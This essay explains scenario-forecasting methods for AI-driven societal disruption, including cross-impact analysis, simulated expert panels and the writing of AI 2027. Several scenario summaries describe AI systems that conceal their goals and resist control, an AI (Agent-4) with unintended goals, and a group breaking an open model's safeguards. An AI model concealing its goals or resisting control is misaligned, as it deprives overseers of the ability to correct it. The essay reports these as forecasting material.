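# Scenario forecasting of societal disruption from advanced AI: how outcomes are generated, weighted and communicated

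## Scenarios, forecasts and societal disruption

Scenario forecasting means describing several ways the future could go and sometimes estimating how probable each one is. Researchers, governments and forecasting groups now apply it to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), particularly to the social upheaval it might cause, such as mass unemployment, riots, the collapse of governments or deaths on a large scale. The practice draws on two traditions. Military and business planners have written scenarios since the 1950s, mostly without probabilities. Forecasters assign probabilities to sharply defined events and later check how often they were right. Work on AI mixes the two, and readers often mistake scenarios for forecasts or vice versa.

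### One event, six kinds of statement

Suppose an analyst is asked whether unemployment in the United States will pass 10% by 2030. Here are six things the analyst could write, using invented figures.

| Kind of statement | The unemployment case |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast | The probability that the unemployment rate passes 10% in at least one month before the end of 2030 is 12%. |
| Projection | If the rate stands at 4.5% at the end of 2026 and rises by 1.5 percentage points a year, it passes 10% during 2030. |
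| Scenario | Companies find that AI can do most clerical work. They stop hiring in 2028 and start layoffs in 2029, consumers cut their spending, and unemployment passes 10% in 2030. |
| Scenario set | The layoffs scenario; a collapse in AI investment that brings on a deep recession; slow adoption, with unemployment near 5%; none of the above. |
| Scenario weight | The layoffs scenario has probability 0.06. |
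| Conditional forecast | If AI can do most clerical work by the end of 2028, the probability that unemployment passes 10% by the end of 2030 is 30%. |

A *forecast* gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a given date, and the definition matters as much as the number. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong record of past predictions). In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Anyone who remembered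 the forecast only as "even odds that a government restricts AI" would have thought it had come true.

A *projection* is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions. The arithmetic behind the one in the table is correct whatever happens to unemployment. The projection becomes a forecast only when somebody says how likely its assumptions are to hold.

A *scenario* describes one way the future could go, with or without a probability. A *scenario set* is a group of scenarios that an author presents together as covering the main possibilities, and a *scenario weight* is the probability given to one of them. An event can happen in several ways, so its probability is different from a scenario weight. In the table, unemployment can pass 10% through layoffs, an investment bust or some route nobody wrote down. The 12% is the probability of the event by any of these routes, while the 0.06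 is the weight of only one.

The best-known AI scenario shows how easily readers lose that distinction. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) narrate the arrival of superhuman AI period by period, with two endings, "race" and "slowdown". They call it one of many possible futures, but they also give predictive accuracy as their goal. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later. These are compatible, since someone might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think it only 25% likely that artificial general intelligence will arrive by the end of 2027.

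The weights in a set of scenarios can sum to 1 only if the scenarios are *exclusive* (no two can both come true) and *exhaustive* (one of them must come true). Published sets are often not exhaustive. For example, an essay by the research group Convergence Analysis describes three scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek: business as usual, human-level AI in about 20 years, and human-level AI in about 5 years. Human-level AI in 12 years doesn't fit well into any of them. This gap matters little if a planner only wants three different worlds in which to test a policy, but it means the weights can't sum to 1. Forecasters usually fix this by adding a *residual scenario* ("none of the above"), weighted by how likely they think it is that none of the described scenarios will come true.

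The last row of the table, the *conditional forecast*, gives the probability of an outcome if a stated condition holds, which doesn't establish that the condition would cause the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes confusion between the two as a known flaw of the format: people ask what is likely if a party wins an election when they want to know what its winning would bring about. For example, forecasters who don't think an emergency jobs programme destroys jobs could still consider high unemployment more likely if Congress passes one in 2028, because Congress tends to pass such programmes when it already sees layoffs coming.

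### Where scenario work comes from

Herman Kahn brought scenarios into strategic planning in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked mainly for the US Air Force. He wrote out step by step how a nuclear war might begin, escalate and end. No two nuclear powers had ever fought such a war, so Kahn had no past cases to draw on. A detailed sequence of events at least let officers and officials see which decisions would matter and when.

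Pierre Wack brought the approach into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s his team presented managers with scenarios in which oil-exporting states limited supply and prices jumped, as then happened with the embargo of October 1973. Wack wanted to change what managers took for granted. He separated developments already under way, which would appear in every scenario, from real uncertainties, which would differ between them. Admirers credit the exercise for Shell's quick response to the crisis, but one company's response to one shock is weak evidence that the method works. Planners in this tradition have mostly declined to assign probabilities to their scenarios, and whether they should is still disputed.

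AI resembles Kahn's problem more than Wack's. Forecasters prefer to start from a reference class, a set of comparable past events whose frequency gives a first estimate. Convergence Analysis points out that many questions about catastrophic AI risk have no clear reference class, and recommends scenarios partly to find out which questions are worth forecasting.

### What "advanced AI" and "disruption" cover

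"Advanced AI" has no settled meaning. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight definitions in current use. Language models largely drafted the review, and human researchers checked and revised it. Its own working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The choice of definition matters for forecasts of disruption, because if advanced AI is defined by its effect on society, predicting that it will transform society is circular.

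"Societal disruption" is an even looser term. The literature uses it for job loss, unrest, state breakdown, loss of trust in institutions and events that kill many people. Governments publish unemployment rates monthly, but unrest and state breakdown can't be counted until someone sets a threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, defines a "major AI-driven harm event" as one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert puts the chance of one by the end of 2050 at 62% (superforecasters 70%, the public 35%). For political breakdown, the institute uses a published democracy index and asks how many of the ten largest economies the index will class as authoritarian in 2040. Two are classed that way today, and the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance of at least two more if AI progress is rapid.

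Several of its questions are conditional forecasts, asked once for a world of slow AI progress, where AI is only a capable assistant, and once for a world of rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

| Outcome | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
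| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 (2025: nearly $21 billion) | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Combining the two columns into an overall forecast would require the probability of each world and some way to account for worlds that fall between the two descriptions.

### Capability, deployment and social effect

A date for "advanced AI" can refer to three different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely in products and workplaces; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs, security or relations between states. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first and economists the last, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs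 until 2045 can both be right.

How long the gaps last is disputed. American factories began to install electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing, because owners had to rebuild plants and routines around it. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, which electric motors could not do. They also cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of this 69-year gap must reflect slow adoption, but some probably reflects only the wording, since answers in such surveys move by a decade or more when the same question is phrased differently.

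AI could have large social effects before AGI arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave a 70% chance that AI will be at least a "technology of the century", on a par with electricity, by 2040. Most of them expect AGI after 2040, if at all.

Because the three targets can diverge, some researchers ask forecasters directly how they are linked. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how far AI progress would accelerate, and what would happen to society, if certain hypothetical AI developments occurred. The survey can indicate where the participants disagree, but 18 people are too few to be good evidence of what experts in general believe.

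### How far forecasters disagree

Forecasters now differ by decades on when advanced AI will arrive. In the survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065; the superforecasters' median is 2047. An expert who held all the median answers would give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects much earlier dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland,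 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier in August, when Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that milestone in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

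Different definitions explain a little of this. The institute's AGI must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the person. The AI Futures Project's milestones can be reached inside a laboratory. But a few years between laboratory and market would not account for the gap between 2028 and 2050, so most of it must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

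The evidence behind the November revision is also hard to check. Its largest single source was a METR report which estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, and that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models. In the blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the direction of the revision but still puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The slower forecasts are also open to doubt. The institute's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already reported 3 hours and 6 minutes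 on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### A running example

A small invented case shows the arithmetic of scenario forecasting from start to finish. **All of its numbers are made up** for illustration.

An imaginary country faces two uncertainties. AI progress is *fast* if, by the end of 2030, AI systems on the market can do most office work more cheaply than staff, and *slow* otherwise. Support for displaced workers is *strong* if, at that date, people who lose their jobs to AI receive at least half their former pay for a year, and *weak* otherwise. The outcome is "serious unrest by 2035", defined as at least 100 deaths in riots and at protests in any single calendar year from 2031 to 2035.

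Slow progress has a probability of 0.6 and fast progress 0.4. The probability of weak support is 0.7 if progress is slow and 0.5 if it is fast, on the assumption that visible layoffs push the government to act. Each scenario's weight is the product of the probabilities along its branch, so slow progress with weak support gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

| Scenario | Scenario weight | Probability of serious unrest by 2035 |
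| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast progress, weak support | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Fast progress, strong support | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Slow progress, weak support | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Slow progress, strong support | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The weights sum to 1 without a residual scenario because "slow" and "weak" each mean "anything else". The drawback is that "slow" covers both a complete halt in AI research and progress just short of the threshold, so the forecast has to use a single probability of unrest for both.

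The right-hand column gives conditional forecasts. Under fast progress, unrest is four times as likely with weak support as with strong support. Countries that pay generous support may be calmer for other reasons, so a government that paid more might not cut its risk to a quarter. A government may still raise its payments after reading the table, which would make the weights inaccurate.

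## Building scenario sets from combinations of factors

The four scenarios in the running example come from crossing two factors, AI progress and support for displaced workers, with two states each. Adding factors makes a set richer but multiplies the combinations. Ten factors with three states each give 59,049 scenarios. That is too many to read, so anyone who builds a set this way needs a rule for keeping a few. The rule can exclude futures that nobody has judged unlikely.

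### The two-axis matrix

The running example uses a layout that planners call a *two-axis matrix*. Workshop participants list the forces that might shape the subject, pick the two that seem most important and most uncertain, give each two opposite states, and write a story for each of the four combinations. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified version of Shell's 1972 planning. One axis is whether the oil exporters' cartel holds together, and the other is whether war breaks out in the Middle East. A united cartel and a war lead to an embargo, while a divided cartel and peace lead to continued growth.

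Four stories are easy to remember, but the author has to add every other factor by hand. In the running example, neither axis covers public opposition to AI, so an author could make it fierce in one story and absent in the next without checking whether that fits. The two axes may also depend on each other. If fast progress always led the government to provide generous support, the story that combines fast progress with weak support would be impossible.

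### General morphological analysis

*General morphological analysis* allows more than two factors. Analysts list all the factors they think matter, give each a few mutually exclusive states, and form every combination that takes one state from each factor. They then compare the states in pairs and remove every combination that contains an inconsistent pair.

Checking pairs of factor states takes much less work than checking every full combination. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) gives the example of four factors with four states each, which produce 256 combinations but only 96 pairs to judge. Ruling out one pair removes all 16 combinations that contain it.

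Suppose the running example gains a third factor, public opposition. It is *high* if, at the end of 2030, most adults want to ban AI from office work, and *low* otherwise. The three factors give eight combinations and 12 pairs of values. If the analysts decide that strong support and high opposition can't occur together, they remove two combinations and keep six.

The method is crude because analysts must either keep or exclude each pair, even when they think it is merely unlikely. Checking pairs can also miss conflicts among three states. For example, a government can combine any two of generous payments, low taxes and low borrowing, but it would struggle to manage all three.

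### Probabilistic cross-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed *probabilistic cross-impact analysis* in 1966. It works with events that either happen or don't. Experts give each event an initial probability and then estimate how much its happening would raise or lower the probability of every other event. A computer simulates the rest:

1. Pick an event at random.
2. Draw a random number to decide whether it happens, using its current probability.
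3. Adjust the probabilities of the events that are still open.
4. Repeat until every event is settled, then start a new run.

After thousands of runs, an event's revised probability is the share of runs in which it happened. The share of runs in which a particular combination occurred can serve as a scenario weight, and neither of the previous methods provides such weights.

It is difficult to get probabilities that are consistent with each other. In the running example, fast progress has a probability of 0.4, and strong support has a probability of 0.5 if progress is fast and 0.3 if it is slow. The overall probability of strong support must then be 0.38 (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3). But an expert asked for an initial probability of strong support might well have said 0.5, which would be right only if fast progress were certain. It is often unclear whether an initial probability already allows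 for the influence of the other events. The simulation still produces a result when the inputs conflict, but that result can depend on the order in which the computer settles the events.

The method also needs a lot of estimates. Fifteen events require 15 initial probabilities and 210 adjustments, one for each ordered pair.

### Cross-impact balances

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's *cross-impact balances*, published in 2006, use scores instead of probabilities. Experts score how strongly each state of one factor favours or hinders each state of another, often on a scale from −3 to +3. To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores each state receives from the states chosen for the other factors. The scenario is *consistent* if every chosen state has the highest sum for its factor.

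Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, write the sum for state $l$ of factor $j$ in scenario $z$ as

$$\theta_{j,l}(z) = \sum_{i \neq j} C_{i \to j}(z_i, l)$$

where $z_i$ is the state of factor $i$ in the scenario and $C_{i \to j}(z_i, l)$ is the score for its effect on state $l$ of factor $j$. The scenario is consistent if $\theta_{j,z_j}(z) \geq \theta_{j,l}(z)$ for every factor $j$ and every state $l$. Ties count as consistent.

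Here are some invented scores for the three-factor version of the running example. Each row shows the effects of one state on the states in the columns.

| | Progress: fast | Progress: slow | Support: strong | Support: weak | Opposition: high | Opposition: low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast progress | | | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Slow progress | | | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Strong support | 0 | 0 | | | −2 | +2 |
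| Weak support | 0 | 0 | | | +2 | −2 |
| High opposition | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 | | |
| Low opposition | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 | | |

The scores reflect the reasoning that layoffs push the government to pay more and make AI less popular, generous payments calm the opposition, and opposition leads to restrictions that slow AI down. Opposition also puts some pressure on the government to pay. The scores within each group add up to zero, as Weimer-Jehle's *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) recommends.

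These are the sums for three of the eight combinations, with the chosen state first in each cell:

| Scenario | AI progress | Support | Opposition | Consistent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast, strong, low | Fast: 0 + 2 = 2; slow: 0 − 2 = −2 | Strong: 2 − 1 = 1; weak: −2 + 1 = −1 | Low: −1 + 2 = 1; high: 1 − 2 = −1 | Yes |
| Slow, weak, high | Slow: 0 + 2 = 2; fast: 0 − 2 = −2 | Weak: 2 − 1 = 1; strong: −2 + 1 = −1 | High: −1 + 2 = 1; low: 1 − 2 = −1 | Yes |
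| Fast, weak, high | Fast: 0 − 2 = −2; slow: 0 + 2 = 2 | Weak: −2 − 1 = −3; strong: 2 + 1 = 3 | High: 1 + 2 = 3; low: −1 − 2 = −3 | No |

Only the first two of the eight scenarios are consistent. In the first, generous payments keep opposition low, so nobody restricts AI, and the resulting layoffs keep the government paying. In the second, opposition holds AI back, so few people lose their jobs and the government sees little reason to pay more. People therefore stay unprotected and hostile to AI.

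An analyst can also start from an inconsistent scenario and repeatedly move every factor to the state with the highest sum. Sometimes this ends in a consistent scenario, but here it cycles from fast/weak/high to slow/strong/high, then to slow/weak/low, and back to fast/weak/high.

The test becomes more useful as the number of factors grows, because indirect effects are hard to follow by eye. The worked example in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* has five factors with three states each, and only 2 of its 243 combinations are consistent. Two of the factors, Tom's opinion and Ray's opinion, are correlated across the consistent combinations even though neither influences the other directly.

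### Consistency and probability

A consistent scenario can still be improbable. The test only checks whether the influences in the matrix would keep each factor in its assumed state, and the matrix may omit important influences. In the example, only low opposition favours fast progress, but fast progress would also require the research to succeed, which has no row in the table.

An inconsistent scenario can also be fairly probable. In the running example, fast progress with strong support has a weight of 0.20, and slow progress with weak support has a weight of 0.42. Each of the two consistent scenarios adds a specific level of opposition to one of these pairs, so their combined weight is at most 0.62. The combinations that fail the consistency test therefore have a combined weight of at least 0.38.

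The combination of fast progress and weak support is inconsistent at every level of opposition. But it has a weight of 0.20 and a 40% chance of serious unrest, so it contributes 0.08 to the overall probability of serious unrest. The other three scenarios in the original table together contribute 0.071. A planner who kept only the consistent scenarios would leave out more than half of the overall probability.

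I expect this problem to recur in work on social disruption, because riots and state breakdown often happen when institutions fail to respond to pressure. Ross and Ross acknowledge a version of it. Their method looks for states in which a system settles, and they say it does not explicitly model the breaks between regimes.

### Three sets about AI

Three published AI scenario sets start from morphological analysis but choose among the combinations of factors in different ways. They are the study by Kilian and colleagues, *The future of AI* (July 2025) by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, and *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) by the British Government Office for Science, which updates a set from 2023.

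| Set | Factors | Combinations | How the authors chose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14, with 3 or 4 states | 15,116,544 | Averaged expert ratings for pairs of states, then clustered them | 4 scenarios |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9, yes or no | 512 | Discarded some combinations, grouped the rest by judgement, revised after expert review | 5 scenarios with 2 endings each |
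| Government Office for Science, 2023 | 5, with 2 extremes | 32 | Removed implausible combinations, leaving 13, then held an expert vote | 5 scenarios |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | 6, scored from 1 to 5 | 15,625 | Revised the 2023 set using new evidence and workshops | 5 scenarios in 3 trajectories |

#### The 2022 study

Kilian and colleagues built scenarios from factors such as the speed of the transition to advanced AI, how widely it spreads, race dynamics and international governance. They asked AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online forums to rate each possible state of each factor separately, and received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. A fast takeoff (a sudden jump in AI capability) got the highest impact rating, 0.88, followed by an arms race at 0.86.

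The likelihood ratings sometimes appear as percentages in the paper, but they aren't probabilities. Respondents rated the likelihood of advanced AI arriving in under 20 years at 0.42, in 20–40 years at 0.66 and in over 40 years at 0.43. Only one of these can happen, so probabilities would total no more than 1, but the ratings add up to 1.51.

The authors then scored pairs of states by averaging the two states' ratings. Artificial general intelligence had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. An algorithm sorted 1,120 such pairs into four clusters with similar scores, and the authors turned these into four scenarios:

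- *Balancing Act*: countries turn inward, AI capability stays low, and advanced AI arrives after about 2062.
- *Accelerating Change*: a few companies become more powerful than states, and technology outpaces institutions. Advanced AI arrives between about 2042 and 2062.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*: general abilities emerge from many connected AI systems, over the same period.
- *Emergence*: an arms race leads to a fast takeoff outside the West before 2042. The authors rate this as somewhat unlikely but with a very high impact.

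The main problem with this procedure is that averaging two separate ratings doesn't measure whether the states fit together. An arms race has a likelihood rating of 0.67 and strong international governance has 0.43. The two would be hard to combine, but their average is 0.55, higher than for the pair above. The procedure did include a step for removing inconsistent pairs, though the example given is the removal of duplicates.

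Clustering by score tends to group mild states together and severe states together, so mixed futures, such as modest AI that causes a social collapse, are likely to be left out. The number of clusters was also a choice, so the data don't show that there are four main futures.

#### The Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept the nine that seemed most useful for policy and most independent of each other. The nine include whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether powerful models are freely available to download, and whether the US and China are in a state-backed race. The team then discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.

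The paper describes four rules for discarding combinations. One removes any combination with a US–China race but no automated AI research, on the grounds that governments wouldn't treat AI as a security priority without the rapid gains such research would bring. By my count, applying all four rules literally leaves 210 of the 512 combinations. The team narrowed the remaining combinations to about ten by judging which were similar and which mattered most to policymakers.

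The Centre's final five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. It presents them using only two variables, fast or gradual progress and centralised or decentralised development, so the result is close to a two-axis matrix. Feedback from twenty outside experts also changed the set. For example, the team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but added a second ending with a long standoff after reviewers argued for it.

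Some of the rules are not based on probability. The Centre left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. Counting scenarios is therefore a misleading way to judge how dangerous open models are.

For forecasts of social disruption, the choice of the nine factors matters more. The Centre considered job loss, defined as AI adding at least five percentage points to US unemployment, but dropped it because it depends largely on what AI systems can do. It also dropped public backlash, which works mostly through its effects on AI development and regulation. These choices make sense for a study of AI development, but they mean that the set does not systematically compare worlds with the same AI and different levels of unemployment, a comparison that someone studying unrest would want.

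Disruption still appears in the stories. In one ending of Plateau, a research collective breaks the safeguards on an openly available model by December 2027. Hackers then use the uncensored versions that circulate online, ransomware overwhelms retailers and local governments, and protests follow in major capitals. In the other ending, people have time to adapt and AI becomes an ordinary tool. Readers therefore can't tell from the scenario's title whether to expect a calm society or a badly shaken one.

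#### The UK government's set

For the 2023 version, the Government Office for Science gave each of five uncertainties two extreme states, which produced 32 combinations. Testing the outcomes against one another cut these to 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The process involved over 70 people.

The 2026 update has six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The office separated labour displacement from adoption after reviewers' comments, because widespread use of AI and widespread job loss are different things. The five scenarios are:

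| AI in 2030 | Scenario | Social effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Job losses mostly limited to certain sectors and junior roles |
| | Open Frontier | Considerable job losses and widespread malicious use |
| As good as most humans at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | An economic boom with many new jobs |
| | Transformation Economy | Widespread job losses, with profits largely going abroad |
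| Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Widespread job losses, and AI systems that conceal their goals and resist control |

The first four scenarios form two pairs. These are useful because each holds AI capability roughly constant and varies its effects. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 out of 5 on capability, but they differ in how many people have access to powerful models and how well defences work.

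Voting for diverse and informative scenarios can easily remove the most probable combination if it looks dull or resembles another candidate. This is consistent with the office's approach, since it doesn't estimate likelihoods and says that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios. But the method gives no reason to treat the five scenarios as equally likely.

The set leaves out two other kinds of future. The authors generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though they accept that law, cost or public distrust could prevent this. More importantly, they exclude any policy response from the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios. In the running example, this would mean removing support for displaced workers as a factor. The resulting scenarios might describe the pressure on a government quite well, but they wouldn't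 show how much unrest to expect once it responded.

### Using AI to simulate the experts

Cross-impact balances need a lot of expert time. With 15 factors and three states each, experts must fill in 1,890 cells (15 × 14 × 9). In a non-peer-reviewed study of Germany's energy transition, Ross and Ross gave this job to one language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which played five experts covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs.

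The simulated panel chose the factors and their states, then scored each cell of the matrix and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The "experts" had instructions to argue and not to agree too quickly, though they had to reach a consensus on every item. A program then ran 10,000 simulations of the period from 2025 to 2050, moving factors towards the states that the matrix favoured. It varied the scores at random, more widely where the panel had reported low confidence, and added further shocks.

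The share of runs on course for net-zero emissions grew by 2050. Another simulated panel, this one of ten stakeholders, chose a pathway in which Germany makes limited use of hydrogen and tightens climate policy in the 2040s. Its instructions were to prefer pathways that reach net zero, so its choice is weak evidence of what real stakeholders would want.

The paper demonstrates that the procedure runs from start to finish. It does not compare the model's scores with those of human experts, or the resulting scenarios with what later happened. Readers can check the reasons given for each score in the transcripts, which total over 250,000 words. This is more than most workshops offer.

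I think simulated experts mostly repeat the model's assumptions. Asking five people can work better than asking one because they know different things and make different mistakes. Five roles played by one model draw on the same training, so when the model is wrong, all five are likely to be wrong together. They also disagree because they were instructed to, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how uncertain the answer is.

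The random variation doesn't solve this. Suppose the model overestimates how strongly public opposition slows AI, giving a score of 3 where the right one is 1. The program will try values scattered around 3, so nearly all the runs will contain the same error, and the results may look robust across thousands of them. For the same reason, the share of runs that end in a given state isn't the probability of that state.

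A simulated panel could still help a small team, since the model may draw on research the team has never read. It is also easy to rerun with different factors. Ross and Ross suggest using several different models as the experts, which might reduce the shared errors, although models trained on similar text will still have some in common. The most informative test would be to have human and simulated panels fill in the same matrix separately, then check which cells differ and whether the differences change which scenarios are consistent.

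### Searching for different scenarios

In an October 2026 paper, Abdelwahed and colleagues describe Polyscene, a program that generates scenarios with a logic solver and no language model. An analyst specifies the starting situation, the actors and their aims, and the events that can happen, with the conditions for each. The analyst also names the *drivers*, the factors whose final states distinguish one scenario from another. The program then searches for sequences of events up to a maximum length and returns one for each combination of driver states it can reach.

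This is framed as a problem of *diversity*. Two stories count as different only if their drivers end in different states, so two routes to the same war count as one scenario. The program doesn't rank the results by likelihood, so it doesn't favour familiar futures. Unlike cross-impact balances, it also produces a chain of events leading to each outcome.

In the simplified Shell example, a limit of three events gives two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, the US resupplies its ally and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows. The limit rules out a divided cartel during a war, which would take more than three events. Polyscene always excludes the remaining combination, a united cartel in a peaceful region, because every scenario must differ from what the organisation already expects.

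This last rule is useful for challenging a planning team's assumptions, but it can remove the most probable future. Anyone weighting a Polyscene set would need to put the expected outcome back in and probably add a residual scenario.

Polyscene was tested on events that had already happened. One test started from a description of relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the US on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of wars between them. With a limit of five events per scenario, Polyscene returned eight scenarios. Across all eight, five pairs went to war, including the three that actually did by the start of 2026. No single scenario contained all three wars, because five events allow at most two.

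Picking five pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because several of these countries were openly hostile in 2021 and most observers could have beaten it. The rules were also written after the wars had happened, and the paper presents the results as an illustration rather than a standalone test.

A second test covered four shipping routes. The scenarios for the Suez Canal included its blockage in March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

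Polyscene depends heavily on what the analyst writes down. The Polyscene paper points out that the program would have rejected the embargo scenario as implausible if the analyst had forgotten to say that the cartel wanted an embargo. For the wars, the analyst could draw on an established catalogue of what countries do to each other. The paper doesn't apply the program to AI, where an analyst would have to decide what AI systems, companies and angry voters might do, and an event missing from that list could never appear in a scenario.

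## Building scenarios from narratives and role-play

A grid of factors describes where a society ends up. In the running example, support for displaced workers is either strong or weak at the end of 2030, and the grid doesn't show how the government got there. Other authors start from the sequence of events, either writing it forward from the present one period at a time or asking people to act it out. The resulting story includes much that a grid omits, but each added detail makes it less probable.

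### How AI 2027 was written

To write a scenario forward in time, an author describes the world at a starting date and asks what each government, company or other actor would probably do next. The answers become the starting point for the next period. This exposes gaps that a summary can hide. A scenario grid can list "mass layoffs" as a state without further detail, but an author who has reached March 2029 must decide which firms are laying people off, whether the government has noticed, and whether an election is due.

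To write *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues started with the period up to mid-2025 and continued to an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They also took comments from over 100 people and ran about 25 role-playing exercises, which they say forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when they discuss AI.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI models to speed up research on the next. China steals one of the models in February 2027. By September the newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human and has goals that OpenBrain never intended. A whistleblower leaks the evidence in October. The story then splits, depending on whether a committee of company and government representatives decides to keep using Agent-4.

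The authors wrote the "race" ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. For the "slowdown" ending, they returned to the point where the two endings split and asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control. Kokotajlo and Lifland found this harder because they had to get from a bad situation to a good outcome. The authors fixed the outcome of the slowdown ending in advance, so its inclusion is not evidence of how likely it is. Readers could still easily take one bad ending and one good ending to mean even odds.

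### The models behind the story

The authors published five supporting forecasts alongside the story. By their own later account, these influenced it to very different degrees:

| Forecast | Subject | Influence on the story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | When AI will match the best human coders, at greater speed and lower cost | Mostly a sanity check |
| Takeoff | How long it takes to get from there to superintelligence | Helped the authors choose milestones; otherwise mostly a sanity check |
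| Compute | How much computing power companies and countries will have | The authors copied the results into the story |
| AI goals | What goals advanced AI systems will end up with | Largely determined the goals of the AIs in the story |
| Security | How easily rivals could steal a model | Partly a sanity check, partly a direct source |

The takeoff supplement to AI 2027 divides AI progress into steps. For each step, it estimates how long human researchers would need without AI help, then how much AI would speed them up. If people alone would take 40 months and AI makes research ten times faster, the step takes four months. In the scenario, getting from superhuman coding to superintelligence takes nine months. The supplement argues that about a year is plausible, while the main text says that progress during 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster.

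Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* credits the supplements with turning a "cool story" into research. This is fair for computing power but too generous for the dates, which depended mostly on the forecasters' judgement. Checking a story against a model can catch a wild guess, but people who build both may stop adjusting them once they agree. Soon afterwards, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

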